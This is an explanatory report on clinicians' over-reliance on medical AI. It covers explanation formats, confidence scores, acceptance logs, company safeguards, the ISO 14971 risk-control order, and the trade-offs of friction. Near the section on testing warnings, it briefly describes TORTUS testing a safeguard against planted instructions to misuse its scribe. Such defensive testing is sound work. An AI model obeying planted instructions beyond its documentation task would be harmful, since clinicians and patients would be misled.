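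A box also helps with only one kind of check. If it surrounds a real abnormality that the AI has misnamed, looking at the spot seems to confirm the suggestion. This may be one reason physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment did so badly when the AI's diagnosis was wrong. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) describes a similar limit in cancer staging, where radiologists determine how far a tumour has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not the logic the AI had used to determine the stage.

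### Checking a written argument

Large language models can give a page of fluent reasoning with a diagnosis. To check it, a physician has to read it, compare it with the patient's images and history, and consider other diagnoses that could fit. This is nearly as much work as diagnosing the patient, so the cost-benefit account predicts that written reasoning will do little to reduce over-reliance.

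Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left uncorrected, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

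| Format | GPT-4's top diagnosis was right | Accuracy gain over no AI (points) | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The last two columns give ranges because results differed depending on whether the explanation was correct. GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong explanation for a correct diagnosis, or a correct explanation for a wrong one. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant.

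Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw its full reasoning or the diagnosis alone, which came with almost no reasoning. The cost-benefit account predicts this. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, which is plausible when it is compared with the ranked list but not with the diagnosis alone.

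The better results with step-by-step reasoning may have come partly from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned at length. Radiologists also followed its correct diagnoses slightly more often in this format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so following it more often would tend to raise their scores. In one analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning than with the diagnosis alone. Another analysis included only patients for whom GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists' accuracy was then 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant advantage.

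The ranked list did surprisingly badly. Doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, but radiologists with the list usually followed GPT-4's first suggestion when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where this happened, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of others. This can't explain why radiologists passed over right answers that were on the list. The ranking may have caused that. If so, designers who want clinicians to weigh competing diagnoses should avoid ranking them.

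### Who does the checking?

Clinicians differ in how much they use an explanation. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied AICare, a working system that three hospital departments in China had helped to develop. It predicts the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. The clinician sees a graph of the patient's risk over time, a list of the factors behind that risk and a written summary from a language model. The clinician can click on a factor to see how it has changed.

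The 16 participants, from nephrology and obstetrics, included physicians, nurses, medical students and an intern. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary digital summary of the record. With AICare, their average confidence rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, and they reported less mental effort. The researchers compared accuracy only for the eight participants at one hospital, where it rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but this difference was far from significant.

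Greater confidence can have drawbacks as well as benefits when accuracy doesn't clearly improve. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included some patients for whom AICare's prediction was wrong, but they don't report separate results for those patients, so their study doesn't show how often clinicians over-relied on it.

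In screen recordings from 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk graph an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for the three juniors. The seniors also moved more often between the patient's history and current results. With AICare, senior clinicians took longer per patient (132 seconds, up from 114), while juniors took less time (75 seconds, down from 111). Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among three juniors. These groups are too small to support any conclusion about accuracy, but the pattern fits the cost-benefit account, because senior clinicians know what to look for and so can check more quickly and are more likely to find an error.

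Interviews suggest that explanations sometimes lead clinicians to question the AI or their own habits. In three examples, the physicians already knew enough to judge the AI's reasons. One chief physician distrusted AICare because it gave weight to a blood marker, cystatin C, in a way that contradicted medical knowledge. Another noticed that the language model had listed "digestive system disease" as a factor when the patient's recorded value for it was zero. The system's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone made an attending physician question her habit of focusing on other results.

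The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies of whether explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. This count gives small studies the same weight as large ones, and performance could improve because clinicians accept more correct advice rather than because they catch more errors. The review also describes studies in which clinicians trusted an AI less after seeing it explain incorrect advice, which is the reaction designers want.

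### Linked sources and confidence scores

Zhu and colleagues recommend linking each statement in a generated summary to the data behind it, which could make written explanations easier to check. To catch the mistake about digestive disease, a clinician could click on "digestive system disease" and see the zero in the record instead of searching for it.

*Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar recommendation. The researchers asked 16 health professionals to review a year of synthetic activity, blood pressure and sleep data, with and without summaries from a language model. The participants valued the quick overviews but worried about over-reliance and about how the system had produced them. The researchers later generated 35 summaries in the same way and found that the averages in them differed from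 the actual data by a median of less than 0.5%.

Neither study measured whether links lead clinicians to reject wrong statements. On the cost-benefit account, links could help because they make checking much quicker, but clinicians may stop clicking if nearly every statement turns out to be accurate. Links also can't reveal omissions. If a summary leaves out a dangerous rise in blood pressure, the clinician has no statement to click on. A link to the right laboratory result confirms the number but doesn't show whether the AI drew the right conclusion from it.

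Confidence scores could help by showing clinicians which suggestions are most worth checking. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and marks 200 as uncertain. If 60 of the wrong suggestions are among those 200, a clinician can examine 60% of the errors by checking only a fifth of the suggestions. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, checking the 200 will cover only about 20 errors, and the clinician may wrongly trust the other 80.

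In two of the experiments described above, the scores didn't depend on whether the AI was right. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the simulated AI's confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%. Jacobs and colleagues gave every top recommendation a predicted 70% to 80% chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months. These experiments therefore can't show whether accurate scores would have helped clinicians catch errors.

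The Johns Hopkins experiment shows that the same confidence score can affect experts and non-experts differently. When the advice was right, non-radiologist physicians did better with boxes than with similar cases only if the AI's confidence score was high, and radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers think that high-confidence boxes especially swayed the non-experts, while radiologists were especially sceptical of similar cases shown with low confidence. The boxes were also more precise when confidence was high, so the score may not have been the only influence.

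How designers present a score matters too. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, veterinary radiologists were much more likely to report findings that scored just above the cut-off for a red triangle than those just below it, although the AI was almost equally unsure about both. The radiologists seem to have treated the triangle more as an instruction to report the finding than as a reason to inspect it more closely.

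## What have companies done on seeing users accept suggestions unread?

A company whose software runs in hospitals can see which suggestions clinicians accept, and sometimes how long they look at each one first. No diagnostic company appears to have reported finding that users accepted suggestions unread, then adding a warning and measuring its effect. Companies have said more about how they look for the problem and what they have built to reduce it, mostly in interviews, blog posts and reports of their own tests.

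### Looking for the problem in usage logs

Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, says it looks for signs of automation bias in its clients' acceptance rates. In October 2025, MedCity News' *How Are Healthcare Leaders Tackling Automation Bias?* quoted its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, telling a conference panel that 100% acceptance is "probably not ideal" because it suggests that users aren't thinking. The article gives no acceptance rates and mentions no product changes.

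Newton's Tree sells hospitals a dashboard for monitoring AI products. According to the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the dashboard tracks how often clinicians agree with an AI, partly to detect automation bias.

Users accepting nearly every suggestion is a reason to investigate, but they would also do this if the model were accurate. Workshop participants in *AI Airlock*, an MHRA programme in which companies explore regulatory problems with the regulator, suggested also looking at how long users spend reviewing an output and how much they edit it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) treats both as indirect indicators, since a long review may only mean that something interrupted the clinician, such as a phone call.

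### Five years of flagged blood clots

The most detailed logs come from radiologists looking for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed the use of a commercial AI product at eight sites of a US hospital system that began rolling it out in 2019. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map. Other scans keep their place.

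Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans that the AI flagged and agreed with 97% of its negative results. The 97% is little evidence of how carefully they checked, because only about one scan in ten shows a clot. Even if the AI flagged scans at random, radiologists would agree with about 90% of its negative results.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year but only 12% or 13% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or stopped checking them so carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, and add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

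Follow-up scans don't settle the question, partly because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Radiologists still differed widely by the fifth year of use, when the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's flags and one at the 95th percentile rejected about half. The 95th-percentile rate had fallen from about 65% to 30% by the second year before rising again, though different radiologists may have been at that percentile each year. Women rejected 11.6% of flags on average and men 18.0%, but years of experience had no clear relationship with rejection.

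Some of this spread is probably chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about 11% of scans, which works out at roughly seven flags a year. Suppose every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any flag. The probability of rejecting none out of seven would be

0.84⁷ ≈ 0.30.

Three in ten of these radiologists would therefore accept every flag in a given year, despite being no less critical than their colleagues. About one in eleven would reject three or more. If a company singled out users with 100% acceptance, it would include many who had simply seen too few flags.

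The logs also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over an alert before signing their report. The group that did this least often (for 8% of alerts) and the group that did it most often (for 45%) both agreed with 81% of flags. A middle group, which did it for 26% of alerts, agreed with 91%. People who engage with the AI very differently can therefore have the same acceptance rate. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so those who ignored the alert may still have examined the scan.

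### Reminders, filters and withheld advice

Heidi makes an AI scribe, which drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. If a clinician signs the draft unread, any error in it enters the patient's record. Acallar (2026) describes on the company's blog a pop-up that reads, "Review your note before use to ensure it accurately represents the visit." Clinicians can also click Verify to compare the note with the transcript and highlight possible discrepancies. The results include a warning that the analysis may be inaccurate.

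Unlike the pop-up, Verify directs attention to particular passages. But clinicians have to choose to run it, and those inclined to sign a note unread are probably the least likely to. Acallar writes that Heidi prevents automation bias but gives no measurements, and doesn't present the reminder as a response to clinicians skipping their reviews.

TORTUS, an AI scribe used in the UK, requires clinicians to review each note before adding it to the record. It also has a filter, called the Shell, that checks the draft against the transcript and any context the clinician typed in, then removes or rewrites unsupported passages. The company tested the filter on real consultations as part of the MHRA's AI Airlock. It reports in its chapter of the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) that the share of passages with unsupported content that could influence clinical decisions fell from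 2.9% to 1.3%.

Those percentages look small, but a note contains many passages. MHRA reports that about 39% of real notes showed signs of such content without active safeguards and 20% with them. The two sets of figures fit together if a typical note has about 17 passages and the errors are independent:

1 − 0.971¹⁷ ≈ 39%, and 1 − 0.987¹⁷ ≈ 20%.

A clinician who signed every filtered note unread would therefore still put such content into about one record in five. The tests measured only the notes, so they don't show how carefully anyone reviewed them. Workshop participants worried that users would check less as the product proved reliable.

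K Health's AI, which advises physicians in virtual urgent care, normally recommends measures such as laboratory tests and referrals. When it calculates an intermediate probability that a patient needs emergency care, it suggests considering a referral to an emergency department and withholds all other recommendations (K Health, 2025). The physician then has no other advice to accept unread, but also loses any that would have been right. K Health describes this as part of the tool's normal operation, not as a remedy for over-reliance.

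Another company, DeepX Health, has considered requiring less checking of its tool for triaging skin lesions. It used an AI Airlock workshop to explore whether a change plan agreed in advance with regulators could let it gradually reduce the requirement for clinicians to confirm the AI's outputs. The MHRA points out that this could alter the tool's risks even if the model stayed the same.

In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (2026), Sebastian Casu, chief medical officer of the software company Elea, advises on preventing automation bias in pathology. He recommends that pathologists see which parts of a slide influenced the AI and record their own assessment before its answer appears. He wants software to label suggestions "for review" instead of "confirmed" and to prompt pathologists to check when they disagree with the AI. He also proposes training in how AI fails and regular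 hospital reviews of disagreements, including who turned out to be right.

These are proposals, not results from an Elea product. Casu writes that better labels and prompts can materially reduce uncritical acceptance, but gives no measurements of the effect. Casu also mistakes the 7% rate of automation bias in the tumour-cell experiment for a share of the cases pathologists initially got right, when it is a share of all AI-aided estimates.

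In their longer analysis of that experiment, Rosbach and colleagues conclude that automation bias was probably not the main bias. Pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Asking them to record that assessment first, as Casu recommends, could strengthen this reluctance.

### Why a warning is the weakest control

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information for users, such as warnings and training. BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a companion document that MHRA cites in its work on explainability, applies the standard to machine learning.

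Controls later in this order tend to depend more on the user. The examples below show roughly where some features of AI tools would fall, though manufacturers could reasonably classify some of them differently.

| Type of control | Example | What the clinician must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | K Health's tool withholds most recommendations in uncertain cases | Decide without the missing advice |
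| Protective measure | TORTUS's filter removes unsupported passages | Find the errors that the filter missed |
| Protective measure | A hard stop requires a typed reason | Give a real reason instead of a stock phrase |
| Information for the user | Heidi's pop-up asks for a review | Read the message, review the note and spot the error |

If clinicians are accepting suggestions unread, they may also skip any written warning a company adds. Under the standard, manufacturers can use warnings and combine them with other controls, but they are expected to consider stronger controls first.

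Suppose an AI scribe makes 100 serious errors and clinicians catch 40, so 60 reach patients' records. A filter that removes 55 of the errors, roughly the proportion in TORTUS's test, leaves 45. If clinicians still catch 40% of those, 27 reach the records. To do as well without the filter, a warning would have to raise the share that clinicians catch from 40% to 73%. The filter's advantage would shrink if clinicians became less careful as errors grew rarer. But even if they then caught only 20%, 36 errors would reach the records, compared with 60 without the filter or a warning.

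Regulators also try to correct misuse by informing users. In April 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to healthcare providers about software that looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries, a common cause of stroke. The software is meant only to move urgent scans up the queue. AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* quotes the agency's concern that providers "may not be fully aware" of this limit and reports its advice not to rely on the software for diagnosis.

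Some products don't examine all the large arteries, so a patient can have a blockage even when the software flags nothing. Fierce Biotech reports that the FDA warned of missed diagnoses, injuries and deaths. The agency was also working with developers to make sure providers received proper instructions, and was evaluating data from real use.

The letter and the instructions only inform users. A warning on each alert would not solve this problem, because the danger arises when there is no alert. Keeping every unflagged scan in the radiologist's queue, as the pulmonary-embolism product did, is a stronger safeguard because it works even if people forget what the software was for.

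### How could a company show that a warning worked?

If clinicians accept fewer suggestions in the months after a company adds a warning, this doesn't show that the warning caused the change or that clinicians made better decisions.

In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the share of flags that radiologists rejected more than halved by the second year, apparently without any new warning. If the company had introduced a warning soon after launch, a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that it made radiologists less critical. The highest rejection rates then rose between the second and fifth years, so a warning introduced in the second year to encourage scepticism would have seemed to work on the radiologists with those rates.

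The company could also overestimate the effect of a warning if it warned only the users who accept everything. In the earlier example, every radiologist had a 16% chance of rejecting each flag, and three in ten accepted all seven in a year. If the company warned those radiologists and the warning had no effect, they would still reject an average of 16% of flags the next year, up from zero. This is called regression to the mean, because people chosen for an extreme result tend to be closer to average the next time.

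A comparison group solves both problems. The company would measure over-reliance for a period without the warning, then show the warning to a random half of its users while the others continued as before. The effect is the difference between the two groups' changes:

effect = (after − before, with warning) − (after − before, without warning).

If over-reliance fell from 50% to 38% among clinicians who saw the warning and from 50% to 45% among the others, the warning would have reduced over-reliance by an estimated seven percentage points, not twelve. The company should assign whole clinicians or departments to each group instead of individual cases, because a clinician who sees the warning in one case may be more careful in the next. If everyone had to get the warning eventually, the company could introduce it at different hospitals on randomly chosen dates.

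Both groups need the same version of the AI throughout the test. Otherwise, a model update could change how many suggestions are wrong or how easy the errors are to spot. The test also has to last long enough for any alert fatigue to appear.

The hardest part is finding out which suggestions were wrong. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of success, takes about

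7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

wrong suggestions in each group. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, that means about 19,200 suggestions per group. The real requirement would be higher, because decisions by the same clinician tend to resemble one another. Experts could not easily review so many cases.

A diagnostic company could instead use later biopsies or follow-up scans where they exist, provided patients were equally likely to have them whether or not the clinician accepted the suggestion. It could also test clinicians on archived cases that the AI got wrong, although clinicians might read more carefully if they knew they were being tested.

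Companies that make AI scribes can identify errors more easily because they can compare the note with the recording. Heidi, for example, could show its reminder to a random half of clinicians and count the unsupported statements left in signed notes. It would also need to count the correct statements that clinicians deleted, and measure the time they spent and the severity of the remaining errors. This audit would require recordings or transcripts of patients' visits, which TORTUS, for one, doesn't routinely keep.

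A warning is also harder to test than a filter. TORTUS could compare notes from the same consultation with the Shell on and off. But a clinician can't review the same note twice as if for the first time, so testing a warning requires comparing different clinicians or different notes.

Finally, the test should include ordinary clinical use. TORTUS had another safeguard, designed to block instructions to use the scribe for anything beyond documentation. It worked well in simulated consultations where testers planted such instructions, but had no significant effect in real ones, where clinicians rarely gave them. A warning could likewise work well against planted errors but do little about the errors clinicians meet at work.

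## What does slowing down cost, and can it be limited to the cases that need it?

A warning that works in ordinary use can still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. It takes clinicians' time whenever it appears, including the many cases where the AI is right. It can cause alert fatigue if it appears too often, and it may lead clinicians to reject good suggestions along with bad ones. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals also found forcing designs more complex to use, but a hospital could accept that if the designs made patients safer.

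The time lost in each case is usually small. Studies that timed clinicians using decide-first designs found delays ranging from nothing to about a minute and a half. But a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day with AI would lose half an hour to a 30-second wait before each suggestion.

False alerts also take up clinicians' time. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian) surveyed 65 US radiologists who had access to a commercial AI product that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. Of these, 34% agreed that the extra time they spent on its false alarms outweighed its benefits, and only 11% said it had made them faster. The survey collected opinions and did not measure reading times. Only 3% said they trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression, so its correct alerts may not change many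 radiologists' minds.

### Ignored alerts and a hard stop

Hospitals had alert fatigue long before AI, from prescribing software that warns about drug interactions. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, note that when there are many alerts, clinicians override important ones as well as trivial ones. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, attribute the modest results of such systems to prescribers' low response to the alerts.

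In another trial published in 2010, also without AI, the same team tested a much stronger alert. It essentially prevented clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding (AHRQ PSNet, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, 2016). The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to this alert or to standard practice.

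The clinicians ordered one of the two drugs 8,826 times, and 342 of those orders triggered an alert, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group, which followed standard practice.

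The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group had behaved like the control group, they would have given the desired response about 26 times instead of 111. The alert therefore stopped roughly 85 extra orders, or about 21 for every delayed treatment. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 orders would have led to serious bleeding, which the trial did not measure. For the four patients whose treatment was delayed, the alert's advice was wrong and the design made it hard to overrule. A hard stop can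 therefore lead clinicians to follow software that is wrong about the patient, which is the error that designers of AI tools want to prevent.

Most prescribing alerts seem to help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But it also describes an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, after which surgical infections rose. Hospitals that add an alert therefore need to track patient outcomes as well as clinicians' compliance.

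### When does friction prevent more errors than it causes?

The break-even test for decide-first designs works for friction of any kind. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, and suppose that friction lowers over-reliance by Δ*O* and raises under-reliance by Δ*U*. It reduces the total number of errors only if (1 − *a*)Δ*O* > *a*Δ*U*, which is the same as

Δ*O* / Δ*U* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

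If an AI is right in 90% of cases, over-reliance has to fall by more than nine percentage points for every point that under-reliance rises.

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 100 wrong. If friction cuts over-reliance from 40% to 25% of the wrong cases, it prevents 15 errors. If it also raises under-reliance from 3% to 6% of the right cases, it adds 27 errors, and the total rises from 67 to 79. In this example, friction reduces total errors only if under-reliance rises by less than about 1.7 percentage points.

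This calculation assumes that all errors do equal harm. If accepting a wrong suggestion does *h* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the friction in the example is worthwhile once *h* exceeds 27/15, or 1.8. The ratio could plausibly be that high when the AI calls a scan clear, because wrongly accepting that result may mean missing a cancer, while wrongly rejecting it may only mean ordering another scan. In other tasks, rejecting a right suggestion does more harm than accepting a wrong one.

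It also assumes that a clinician who rejects a wrong suggestion always reaches the right answer, and that one who rejects a right suggestion always reaches a wrong one. Both are true of yes-or-no questions. But a physician choosing among dozens of diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one. If only a share *q* of those rejections lead to the right answer, friction has to clear a higher bar:

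Δ*O* / Δ*U* > *a* / (*q*(1 − *a*)).

When a physician is choosing a treatment, the second-best option can be nearly as good as the best, so rejecting correct advice may do less harm than the formula implies.

### What better AI does to the sum

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 gives an idea of how much *q* can matter. Its system, MAI-DxO, started from a patient's first complaint, then asked questions and chose tests before making a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right in 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians, who could use reference materials, were right in 36.1%. In 325 emergency cases, the system was right in 80.3% and physicians in 46.8%.

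At 83.2% accuracy, *a*/(1 − *a*) is about 5. If friction changed reliance by the same amounts as in the example above, the 15-point fall in over-reliance would prevent about 25 errors per 1,000 hard cases, and the three-point rise in under-reliance would add about 25, so the two would cancel out. But this assumes physicians reach the correct diagnosis every time they reject a wrong one. If they were right only 36% of the time, as they were when working without the AI, friction would prevent nine errors and still add 25. To break even, over-reliance would have to fall by almost 14 points for each point that under-reliance rose, or by almost nine points in the emergency cases.

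Even 36% may be too high, since the cases the AI gets wrong could also be harder than average for physicians. On the other hand, the study used simulated cases, and a physician who examines a real patient may know things that the AI does not. The study also compared the AI with physicians who never saw its suggestions, so the changes in reliance here are assumptions.

General friction, which applies to every case, becomes steadily harder to justify as AI gets more accurate. The table uses the same assumed changes in reliance, with each case treated as a yes-or-no question and a 30-second delay added to all 1,000 cases.

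| AI accuracy | Fall in over-reliance needed per point of under-reliance | Errors prevented | Errors added | Minutes of delay per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 points | 30 | 24 | 17 |
| 90% | 9 points | 15 | 27 | 33 |
| 95% | 19 points | 7.5 | 28.5 | 67 |
| 98% | 49 points | 3 | 29.4 | 167 |

This friction would be worthwhile with an AI that is 80% accurate, but not with one that is 90% accurate. At 98% accuracy, the friction would take nearly three hours of clinicians' time for each error it prevented, and would cause about ten other errors.

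The benefit may also shrink because clinicians who rarely see the AI fail tend to watch it less closely, and the errors that remain after years of improvement are probably hard to spot. The table doesn't account for this. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that current language models tend to write fluently and confidently, and can't reliably signal when they are unsure. Pausing to check a suggestion does little to help clinicians if nothing in the text looks suspicious.

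But clinicians who trust an accurate AI may over-rely on it more often to begin with, so friction could reduce their over-reliance more.

Not every design raises under-reliance. The disclaimers that Vicente and Matute tested with students and online participants had no noticeable effect on how often people rejected correct answers. If the same were true of clinicians, any errors the disclaimers prevented would be a gain however accurate the AI was, and the hospital would only have to weigh that gain against the time the disclaimers take.

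### Interrupting only the doubtful cases

The obvious way to lower the price is to interrupt clinicians only when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty (2025)* describes a version called selective friction. The user always sees the model's prediction, and a yellow flag appears beside it when the model is unsure. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes-or-no prediction in which the model gives "yes" a probability *p*, it is

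*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when *p* is 50% and falls to zero as the model becomes certain. It is 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.47 bits at 90%, so an interface that flagged answers above 0.5 bits would interrupt the user at 80% but not at 90%. The design assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

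In the earlier example of useful confidence scores, the AI marked 200 of its 1,000 suggestions as uncertain, and those 200 included 60 of its 100 errors. If friction applies only to those 200 cases and changes reliance by the same amounts as before, it prevents nine errors and adds about four, a net reduction of about five. Friction on all 1,000 suggestions would have produced a net increase of 12 errors and interrupted the clinician five times as often.

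Limiting the slowdown to the cases that need it is also harder when errors are rare. A hypothetical detector flags 80% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones. If the AI errs in 10% of 1,000 cases, the detector raises 80 justified warnings and 90 false ones. If the AI errs in 2%, the detector raises 16 justified warnings and 98 false ones. Its detection rates are the same, but about six out of seven warnings are now false, and clinicians could reasonably stop reading them. Del Gaizo and colleagues mention the same effect in radiology, where a detector with good test results can seem inaccurate to its users because few patients have the condition.

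A designer could also hide doubtful suggestions, as K Health does with most of its recommendations in uncertain cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, first without AI and then with a real model's predictions for three possible causes. For 134 of them, the software hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

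On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. Replacing the prediction with a message recovered only part of the loss. Clinicians who saw the message also left significantly more conditions untreated than they had without AI, which may be the more dangerous mistake in these patients. They had all ticked a box to confirm that a hidden prediction could be positive or negative, but some may still have assumed that it was negative.

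The researchers chose which predictions to hide by looking up the correct diagnoses, which no product can do. Real software would hide fewer wrong predictions and more correct ones. The result is therefore discouraging, although the cases without AI always came first, and that order may have contributed to it.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest test of selective interruption in real care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review what the officers enter in the patient's record.

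In AI Consult, unlike most of the designs discussed so far, the clinician makes the decisions and the AI criticises them. Its interruptions push clinicians towards the AI's advice instead of slowing them down before they accept it. It can therefore show whether software can choose when to interrupt well enough that busy clinicians respond, but it provides less evidence about over-reliance.

In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. The second version runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes with an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe its three responses:

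| Response | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concerns | Nothing, but can open the message |
| Red pop-up | A possible safety problem | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

The red response is a soft stop, since a clinician who has acknowledged it can leave the decision as it was.

Penda put much of its work into deciding when to interrupt. Early versions showed red too often because of gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those gaps. In testing, acknowledging one pop-up could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. Penda had also tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Without the green tick, clinicians sat waiting in case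 an alert was coming.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. The study, which OpenAI funded and helped to write, covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. They also made 32% fewer history-taking errors. But the physicians who judged the errors worked from written notes and agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may have made the same care look better.

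The pop-ups had little effect by themselves. In the first month, diagnostic errors were reduced by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, and neither reduction was statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the warnings. Penda then made the alerts more reliable, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% among those without it.

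Red warnings also became less frequent with use, the opposite of what usually worries designers. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, though clinicians may partly have learned what to write to avoid the pop-up. Some clinicians still complained of too many prompts, and those who ignored red warnings most often got worse towards the end.

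The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If that difference is typical, Penda's clinicians spent roughly an extra hour for each diagnostic error they avoided, and also avoided one or two treatment errors in that time.

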